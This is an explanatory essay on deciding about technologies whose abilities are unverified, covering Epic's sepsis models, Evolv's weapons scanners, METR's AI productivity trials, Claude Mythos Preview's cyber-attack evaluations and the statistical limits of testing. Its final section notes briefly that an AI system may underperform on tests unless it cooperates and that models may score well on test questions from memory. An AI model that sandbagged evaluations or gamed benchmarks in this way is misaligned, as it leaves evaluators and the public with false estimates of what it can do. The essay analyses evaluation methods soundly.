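# Deciding about technologies whose capabilities have not been verified

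## What makes a technology's capabilities uncertain

Hospitals, armies, companies and governments regularly have to make decisions about a technology before anyone independent of its maker has shown what it can do. They may have to decide whether to adopt it, whether to restrict it, or how to prepare for someone else using it. A capability is unverified if people say or fear that a technology has it, but no independent party has confirmed it or ruled it out. Some of the best-documented cases come from medicine, because hospitals keep records that let researchers check claims afterwards.

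Suppose a software vendor offers a hospital a program that reads every inpatient's record at short intervals and scores the patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills when treated late. The hospital's only evidence of how well the program works is an accuracy figure on the vendor's information sheet. The hospital's *options* are the things it can do: switch the program on in every ward, run it silently for some months while staff compare its scores with what happened to the patients, or decline it. A *state* is one way the facts may turn out. This example uses two states: the program works as claimed, or it works much worse. An *outcome* is what follows from one option in one state.

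| Option | The program works as claimed | The program works much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it on everywhere | Staff treat some patients hours earlier | Staff chase false alarms and may trust a silent screen |
| Run it silently first | The same benefit, some months late | The hospital finds out, at the price of the trial |
| Decline it | Patients go without a useful warning | The hospital loses nothing |

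Decision rules, which pick a row when nobody knows which column is the true one, start from a table like this.

The hospital is invented, but hundreds of American hospitals have been in the same position. They installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 76 to 83%, which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. In 2021, researchers at one university hospital tested the program on close to 40,000 of their own hospital stays and got 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

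### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of what such a hospital lacks. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation (dice) or from past records (fire insurance). He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of instances to count.

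The hospital faces both risk and uncertainty. The number of patients who will develop sepsis next year is close to a risk, since the hospital has years of records and the rate changes slowly. Whether this version of the program will work on these wards is an uncertainty. Grouping it with earlier products and counting how many of their vendors' claims held up would give a frequency that depends on which products are chosen, because they differ in method, in the illness they address and in how candid the vendor was.

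Knight doubted that the distinction always matters for conduct. He wrote that a person who faces a single isolated case expresses an opinion as odds and then treats those odds like any others. But he thought few cases are isolated in that sense, because an intelligent person would hardly regard one that way unless a whole fortune or a life were at stake. Decisions that involve several people raise another difficulty, because the vendor, the head of intensive care and the finance director can each express an opinion as odds, and the three sets of odds may be far apart, with no records to settle who is right.

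Disagreement of this sort is part of the definition of deep uncertainty that Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed at RAND, an American non-profit institute for policy research. Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model, meaning an account of how the things that matter affect one another;
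- the probabilities to put on the uncertain quantities in that model;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

They were thinking of policy over many decades, and their worked example was global sustainable development. The definition also fits smaller decisions, and the sepsis case has all three parts of it.

The dispute over the 63% was largely about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had trained its program on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

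Even if they had agreed on that, they would still have needed a probability that a figure from the vendor's test sites would hold at another hospital, and nobody had one. People may also disagree about values. If staff set the program to sound an alarm at lower scores, it catches more cases but raises more false alarms. A ward nurse and an intensive-care physician may reasonably disagree about how many false alarms one caught case is worth, and more data on accuracy would not resolve that disagreement.

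By RAND's standards, the hospital's uncertainty is fairly shallow, because a silent trial of some months would replace most of the guesswork about probabilities with local records. Century-long policies can't be tested this way. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that expert predictions can undermine trust in those conditions, because both experts and officials are sure to be surprised. He and his colleagues prefer robust decision making, a search for options that do tolerably well across many possible futures.

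### Why a capability stays unverified

Sometimes outsiders cannot examine the evidence or the product. A company that wants to sell medical software in the European Union must submit clinical evidence to obtain a CE mark, the certificate required for sale, but the public cannot see that evidence. Buyers therefore depend on published papers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) looked for papers on 173 certified AI products that were on sale in March 2023 and found none for 34% of them, down from 64% in 2020. Only 45% of the 421 papers it added to the earlier review were independent of the vendor. A narrower review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found no public peer-reviewed evidence for 6 of 16 certified products that analyse lung nodules. Even a serious buyer may be unable to operate the system itself. *Guidance on selecting and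 evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes an arrangement in which the vendor processes the hospital's images and sends back the results. The hospital learns how well those results fit its own patients, but it has not watched the system work and cannot rule out that someone edited them.

Access to a technology is little help when nobody has a good test of what it can do. Singh remarked that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often not while it is unfolding, which is when an early-warning program has to be right. Measured performance also depends on which of the program's scores are counted. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's program in two ways over the same 31,951 hospital stays. The area under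 the curve was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every score the program had produced. The first figure is more useful to a hospital that wants a list of people to watch, and the second to one whose nurses must answer each alert as it comes.

Products also change faster than researchers can test them. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. The first outside test of it at several centres, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), did not come out until February 2026. Generative AI has moved even faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used it in 2025,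 up from 32% in 2024. If a careful multicentre test takes four years, many buyers will have replaced the product by the time the results appear.

Secrecy differs from other obstacles because the holder knows what the technology can do and has reasons not to reveal it. During the Second World War, Britain read messages that German forces had enciphered on the Enigma machine, and it kept this secret until the 1970s. A government that keeps such a secret makes no claim that outsiders could check, and they cannot distinguish it from a government that lacks the capability. Companies are usually less secretive, advertising the capability but withholding the evidence. The Michigan researchers, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

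These obstacles are worth distinguishing because removing one does not remove the others. If a law opened every vendor's files, it would still be unclear how to score a sepsis alarm. Even a perfect scoring method would be of limited use for a version the vendor had already withdrawn.

### Two ways of being wrong

Someone who acts on an unverified claim about what a program can do may credit it with an ability it lacks or overlook one it has. These mistakes about the program are different from the mistakes it makes about patients.

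Hospitals that took the figures for the first version of Epic's sepsis program at face value risked crediting it with an ability it didn't have. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in the Michigan test, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. According to the University of Michigan, only 12% of those alerts concerned a patient who had sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, then, staff would have received about 180 alerts, of which about 22 were real, while about 44 other patients with sepsis triggered none. Nurses and doctors have to answer the false alarms, and patients may be treated late if someone takes the lack of an alert to mean they don't have sepsis. It is unclear how many patients were treated late for this reason, because clinicians still look for sepsis when they have a program, and a missing alert does harm only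 where someone was relying on it.

The second version shows what the opposite mistake would cost. A hospital that had watched the first version fail had good reason to discount Epic's new figures of 0.83 to 0.86. This time they held up: Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. They ran both versions on the same patients and set each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients whom the old version flagged, 7 to 14% had sepsis, and for the new version the share was 13 to 26%. Yet more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Their reasons are not on record and may have had nothing to do with doubting Epic. Whatever the reasons, their staff probably answer more false alarms than they need to, and some of their patients may wait longer for treatment. (The comparison is not quite clean, since all four health systems had adjusted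 the new version to their own past patients before switching it on. Nor did the study test whether the new version reduced deaths.)

In the same test, the old version scored 0.65 at the worst of the four sites and 0.84 at the best, so a claim of 76 to 83% could be badly wrong in one hospital and about right in another. This complicates the two columns of the hospital's table, because whether a program works as claimed depends on where it is used as well as on the program itself.

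A hospital tends to notice that it bought a bad patient-monitoring program sooner than it notices that it passed up a good one. People eventually complain about false alarms, but there is no similar sign when a better program would have flagged a patient three hours earlier. The reverse can be true of a feared technology. A government may spend money for years on defenses against a weapon its rival does not have, without learning that they were unnecessary. If it overlooks a real weapon, an attack may reveal the mistake.

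### What a system can do, and what happens when people use it

The accuracy figures so far measure what a program can do, and even good figures leave more uncertainty about what it will do in use than one might expect. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap and the researchers had to leave them out, so the site's 0.82 describes only the other 70%. The setting that caught 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting. At each site's own setting, staff would have had to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. After enough such alerts, people stop responding promptly. *From Algorithm to Bedside*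 also warns of the opposite problem, automation bias, in which clinicians defer to the program when their own judgement would have been right.

Radiologists have a scale that separates these questions. In the version Antonissen and colleagues used, levels 1 and 2 cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is by itself. Level 3 covers whether it improves a doctor's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 whether its benefits to society justify its cost. Only about 24% of the newer papers reached level 3 or above. The lung-nodule review found 60 studies, of which one examined treatment and none examined patients' health or costs, so a buyer could read them all without learning whether the software helps patients live longer.

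Much of the checking falls to hospitals. The US health department's office for health technology (ASTP, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals said they had evaluated it for accuracy, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after installation. These figures are self-reported, and ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models.

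How other people will use a technology is also uncertain, because it depends on their aims, which tests of the technology do not measure. Federal agencies judge American hospitals on their sepsis rates, so a program that a vendor sells to warn nurses may also interest managers who want better ratings. Uses can also interact. Richwine and colleagues found that 45% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 to produce or suggest billing codes from patients' charts. In such a hospital, a sepsis program trained on billing codes, as Epic's first version was, would learn from labels that another program had helped to write.

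## How much to believe a developer's claims

The hospital that has only a vendor's information sheet already has some opinion of sepsis programs in general. How much the sheet should change that opinion depends on how often makers of working programs claim success, compared with makers of failing ones. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the claim if the program works, divided by its probability if the program fails. If the ratio is 1, the claim carries no information, however confident its wording.

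Suppose that 20% of products of this kind work, that 95% of the makers of working products claim success, and that 80% of the makers of failing products claim it too. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.) The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19. To update its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the hospital multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.25 times 1.19 is about 0.30. That is a probability of 23%, only three percentage points higher than before the hospital read the sheet.

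Now suppose that someone independent tests the product, with a test that 90% of working products pass and 10% of failing ones. The ratio for a pass is 9, the odds rise from 0.30 to about 2.7, and the probability to 73%. The same sums are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 products, of which 200 work:

| What the hospital learns | Working products | Failing products | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
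| The maker claims success | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| The maker claims success and the product passes the test | 171 | 64 | 73% |
| The maker makes no claim | 10 | 160 | 6% |

People who disagree about the starting figure can still use the ratios. A head of intensive care who begins at 50% goes to 54% on hearing the claim and to 91% after the test. A finance director who begins at 5% goes to 6% and then to 36%. They still disagree at the end, but the test changed both estimates far more than the claim did. The calculation assumes that the maker can affect the test result only by building a product that works. If the maker can influence the test in other ways, a failing product passes more often and the ratio falls.

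### Cheap talk and silence

Many makers of failing products claim success because they risk little by doing so and may make a sale. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information a message can convey in such conditions. In their model, someone who knows the facts sends a message to someone who does not, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the message is free to send and the receiver cannot check it.

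Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to order an amount equal to the quality, and the vendor wants the buyer to order 0.1 more than that. The buyer can't take a precise figure at face value, because the vendor would inflate it. But a coarse report can still be honest. If the vendor reports only whether quality is below or above 0.3, the buyer orders the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A vendor whose product is at exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so vendors with products above or below 0.3 gain nothing by lying. If the vendor wants the buyer to order at least 0.25 more than the quality, the buyer can't learn anything from even a coarse report.

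A vendor that earns a fee for every installation wants the sale whether or not the program works, so if it risks nothing by claiming success, its claim has a ratio of 1. The example uses 1.19 because some makers hold back for fear of a lawsuit or damage to their reputation. If these fears stopped all but 20% of makers with failing products from claiming success, the ratio would be 4.75, and the same claim would raise the hospital's belief from 20% to 54%. Penalties for false advertising therefore help honest makers as well as buyers, because they give buyers more reason to believe makers' claims.

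A more hopeful theory applies when makers can prove their claims. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should then treat silence as bad news. Suppose five makers each sell one product, and the products are worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 to a buyer. The makers can show or withhold their evidence but cannot fake it. If none of them shows any, buyers pay the average, $30,000, so the makers of the two best products gain by showing theirs. Buyers then know that a silent maker has one of the other three products, worth $20,000 on average, so the maker of the $30,000 product shows its evidence too. That lowers the average to $15,000, and the maker of the $20,000 product does the same. Only the maker of the worst product stays silent,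 and buyers can infer that its product is worth $10,000.

This argument works only if buyers know that the maker has evidence and the maker can easily show it. A radiology company that has published nothing may have been unable to afford a study, although in Europe it must at least have given clinical evidence to a certifier. The argument fails altogether when buyers cannot check claims, because a maker with poor results can then say "excellent" as easily as anyone else instead of staying silent. In the table above, silence would cut the hospital's belief from 20% to 6%, but only 170 makers in 1,000 are silent.

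### Selective reporting

A maker can also mislead buyers without stating anything false, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. A failing product passes the test described earlier 10% of the time, but if its maker runs ten such tests with independent results, the chance of at least one pass is 65%. Nearly every working product would also pass at least once, so a buyer who sees one pass and suspects nine unpublished attempts should raise the estimated probability that the product works from 23% to only about 31%. A pass on a single test announced in advance would have justified 73%.

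The American case against Evolv Technologies shows how a maker can weaken a test that buyers take for independent. Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Express, and schools make up about half of its business. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv's advertising had falsely promised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, scanners in schools had missed weapons but raised alarms at laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

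A scanner can catch more weapons at one setting and ignore more laptops at another, so a buyer needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same setting. Evolv also called its product a "weapons detection" system and denied that it was a metal detector. The complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

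Evolv had also advertised validation by a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint's allegations that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped to design the experiment, had worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and had sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a favourable 25-page report that Evolv released in 2022 and a 52-page version that it withheld. The longer version became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a public-records request. It showed that the scanner found most guns but missed two very small handguns on two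 passes, and detected 58% of knives.

Because the parties settled, no court ruled on these allegations. Evolv told NBC Chicago that it disagreed with them, that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, and that the inquiry concerned old marketing materials. The settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection or false alarms unless it has evidence produced objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying or had installed more scanners after 45 days of use. Those schools depended less on Evolv's claims because they had used the scanners themselves.

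### True figures that mislead

Epic's sepsis program also did worse in the 2021 Michigan test than Epic had reported, though nobody has accused the company of editing a study. The gap arose largely because the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. The dating matters to a buyer because a program can score well by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan test, the program flagged 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

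Later studies of the first version mostly agreed with Michigan. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and found an average area under the curve of 0.65 for the sepsis program. But results varied, and Tuttle and colleagues cite outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Some of this spread comes from differences between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, so Epic's figure was most likely to mislead the hospitals where sepsis was most common.

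The second version did better in the four-site test described earlier. Wong and colleagues also compared its alerts with when clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, for instance by ordering antibiotics. When the program was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the site. This doesn't establish whether staff could have used those hours well, but the new version was at least not just flagging cases they already suspected.

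Even so, the new version's score depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, before deciding whether to use it. This is a real example of the middle row of the hospital's table. Across 198,494 hospital visits, the area under the curve was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for its quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research, and 0.85 under the one public-health officials use to track sepsis.

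In about two-thirds of those visits, the patient went to the emergency department and then home. Most such patients are easy to tell from those with sepsis, which raises the overall score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the three figures fell to 0.84, 0.75 and 0.69. A vendor with these data could truthfully advertise 0.94 to a hospital whose main difficulty was telling which sick inpatients had sepsis. Under the research definition, at the setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the program caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

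### What satisfied users can tell a buyer

Buyers who distrust a vendor often ask people who already use the product. Users generally have nothing to sell, but they can still be wrong about what the product does for them. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, found an example of this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from projects they knew well. Before each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, the programmers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it would not help.

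The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing 246 tasks between them, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the tool's effect, and months of using it had scarcely corrected them. A vendor could therefore have honestly quoted their mistaken estimates.

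The size of the slowdown is less certain than the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average, so an AI had less to add than it would on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. The tools also dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since.

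A follow-up that began in August 2025 estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) called the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

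METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured, because AI seemed most useful for the people and tasks missing from the study. In a progress report, METR (2026) went further and wrote that the data suggested "material acceleration" from newer models. That is plausible, but it rests partly on programmers' own accounts of when AI helps them, which the earlier trial had found unreliable. Refusal to work without a tool is good evidence that people like it, but weaker evidence that it saves them time.

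### Danger as advertising

A company can exaggerate the dangers of its own product, though readers may not expect it to. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a maker's boasts about what a technology can do and turns them into fears. For example, a critic who warns that targeted advertisements control people's minds is repeating the sales pitch of the firms that sell them. Vinsel was writing about critics, but companies can issue the same kind of warning.

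The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column by Parmy Olson, argues that AI companies use warnings about their models as marketing. When a company calls a model too dangerous to release, it also tells investors and regulators that the model is very capable. Olson adds that studies going back to the 1940s found that people trust an argument more when the speaker admits its weaknesses. Her example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI eventually released it and, in her account, the only result was more curiosity about what the company was building.

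A company's warning about its own product can be true even if the company benefits from issuing it. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the product was dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't change the listener's estimate of the danger. In particular, the company's motive is no reason to think the product *safer* than before. A warning counts for more if issuing it is expensive, and a company that withholds a product usually gives up revenue, though outsiders may not know how much. When Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, withheld a model in April 2026, some critics suggested that it lacked the computing capacity to offer the model widely, in which case holding it back would have cost little. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that suggestion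 and calls it speculation.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic claimed that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system behave against its owner's interests. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

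*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie, accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but objected that it had shown the public only its successes. The most important missing number was the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model reported a flaw in code that had none. In tests of similar models, researchers had found that those which caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that programmers had already corrected. Anthropic did report that its contractors had checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them, but agreement about severity does not show how many other reports were worthless. A small team could sort the reports if the model produced one false report for every real flaw, but if it produced 100, both the team and an attacker would need a great deal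 of skilled labour.

A developer that has found real flaws has good reason to withhold the details of any that remain unrepaired, since publishing them could help attackers. Readers can therefore infer little from its silence about whether individual flaws exist. This reason does not apply to an overall false-alarm rate, which would not help anyone attack a particular program. Schneier and Lie asked for mandatory disclosure of such aggregate figures and for independent audits. Anthropic may have had other reasons for omitting the rate, such as the labour of checking thousands of reports, but a reader could reasonably count the omission slightly against the claim.

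Schneier and Lie also questioned how far ahead Mythos was. Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This weakens the claim that Mythos was exceptional, although a team that starts from a published example may already know where to look. But it is weak evidence against the danger itself, because if cheap public models can find the same flaws, withholding one expensive model protects less than Anthropic implied, and defenders have more reason to hurry.

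Other sceptics doubted the conditions of the tests. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who did not doubt some of the results but could not tell how much of the work humans had done. Yet Marcus also wrote that Mythos might do serious damage even if it was unreliable outside coding and mathematics, and he praised Anthropic for restraint. He argued that governments should oversee such releases because outsiders could not tell a real warning from an advertisement.

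The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supplied evidence from outside the company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

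This was much better evidence than Anthropic's announcement, because earlier models had failed the same exercise and AISI had no model to sell. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no defenders and the exercise did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms on a real one. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. In another simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the equipment, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack factories or power plants.

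AISI's exercises tested only part of what Anthropic had claimed. The model found and exploited weaknesses that testers had prepared, which makes it more believable that it could find unknown ones in real software. The exercises did not measure how many unknown weaknesses it had found, or how many of its reports were false. Organisations with access later provided some of that evidence. Anthropic reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Mozilla had to repair its own code, so it had little reason to count flaws that were not there. On false alarms, Anthropic quoted the security company XBOW, which praised the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" for the amount of text it processed. This is encouraging, but it is a customer's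 praise that Anthropic chose to repeat, and it does not include the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie had asked for.

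## What testing can establish, and what it cannot

When a system succeeds at a task in a test, it shows that it can do that task under the test's conditions. A failure shows less, because testers with more time, better tools or a cleverer approach might have got the system to succeed. Successes therefore set a *lower bound* on ability, a level the system at least reaches. Claude Mythos Preview's three completed attacks on AISI's simulated network set such a bound, even though its other seven attempts failed. An *upper bound*, a level the system does not exceed, is much harder to establish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on evaluating AI, argues that behavioural tests give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound unless the system cooperates.

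A weapons scanner cannot deliberately underperform in a test, so testers can at least put a statistical upper bound on how often it fails, although that bound falls slowly as they run more tests.

### How much a clean record excludes

Suppose inspectors carry knives through a school's scanner 60 times, and it raises the alarm every time. A scanner that misses 5% of knives would still do this about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the result does not prove that the scanner catches every knife.

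If the miss rate is p, the chance that n independent trials produce no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate they leave open | Misses at that rate in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
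| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

(The table uses the exact formula. The shortcut is poor for ten trials, where it gives 30%.)

Even a perfect scanner would have the same bound after 60 trials, so the bound is not an estimate of the miss rate. People who say that they "cannot rule out" a danger may mean only that they lacked the resources to run enough trials to lower the bound. Rare failures take the most trials to exclude, and they matter most for products that people use very often or that can do great harm in a single failure.

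Small samples also give only a rough estimate of the rate of something that does happen. If a system succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, as Mythos did, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, about one in 40 sets of ten attempts would include three or more successes, and if it were 65%, about one in 40 would include three or fewer. Someone using the system might therefore need an average of 15 attempts to succeed once, or fewer than two.

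Ten attempts each are also too few to rank two systems. Suppose one succeeds three times and the other never does. If the two were equally good, three successes between them would all come from the same system about one time in five.

### When the arithmetic fails

These formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Sixty passes with the same kitchen knife mostly test whether the scanner detects that knife, and more passes with it would provide little evidence about folding knives.

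AI tests often run the same task several times. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks. In the extreme case where all runs of a task agree, 60 runs without a failure across ten tasks count as only ten trials, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 5%.

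A large sample does not help if it contains the wrong cases. If Mass General Brigham had tested Epic's sepsis program on ten times as many visits, most of them again by patients who were easy to classify, it would only have measured more precisely how the program performs on easy cases.

The assumption of random trials does not hold when someone is looking for a weakness. A scanner might miss 0.1% of weapons across a fair sample of weapons and ways of carrying them. But a student who finds a combination it misses can use it every day, and for that student the miss rate is close to 100%.

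### Errors in the test itself

Testers may not try hard enough to bring an ability out. An AI model usually works inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model fail. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and corrects failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model was allowed enough text to work with. This work typically takes at least one to two weeks. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service could spend months on a model after its release, so two weeks of failed attempts are only weak evidence that they would fail too.

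A model may also have seen the test questions or their answers during training, and can then score well from memory on problems it could not otherwise solve. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which helps against memorised answers but less against training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that developers already train models on the kinds of security puzzle and machine-learning job that METR uses, probably for commercial reasons. The gains may not carry over to other work. The post counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured ability considerably.

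A program that scores answers can reject correct work or accept bad work. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. But an automatic check covers only what its author thought to check. In other research, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Even correctly scored tasks may be easier or harder than real work. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR defines length as the time a human expert needs for the task, and the model often finishes sooner. To estimate the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's chance of success to task length and finds where it crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and computer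 security, and each has clear instructions and an answer that a program can mark. METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of further differences between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. This seems too strong, since a model that fails at tidy programming tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. But his objection is a reason not to take an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can do a day's office work. Tests can also be harder than real use. For example, METR's agents work alone, whereas a programmer who uses AI can step in when it gets stuck.

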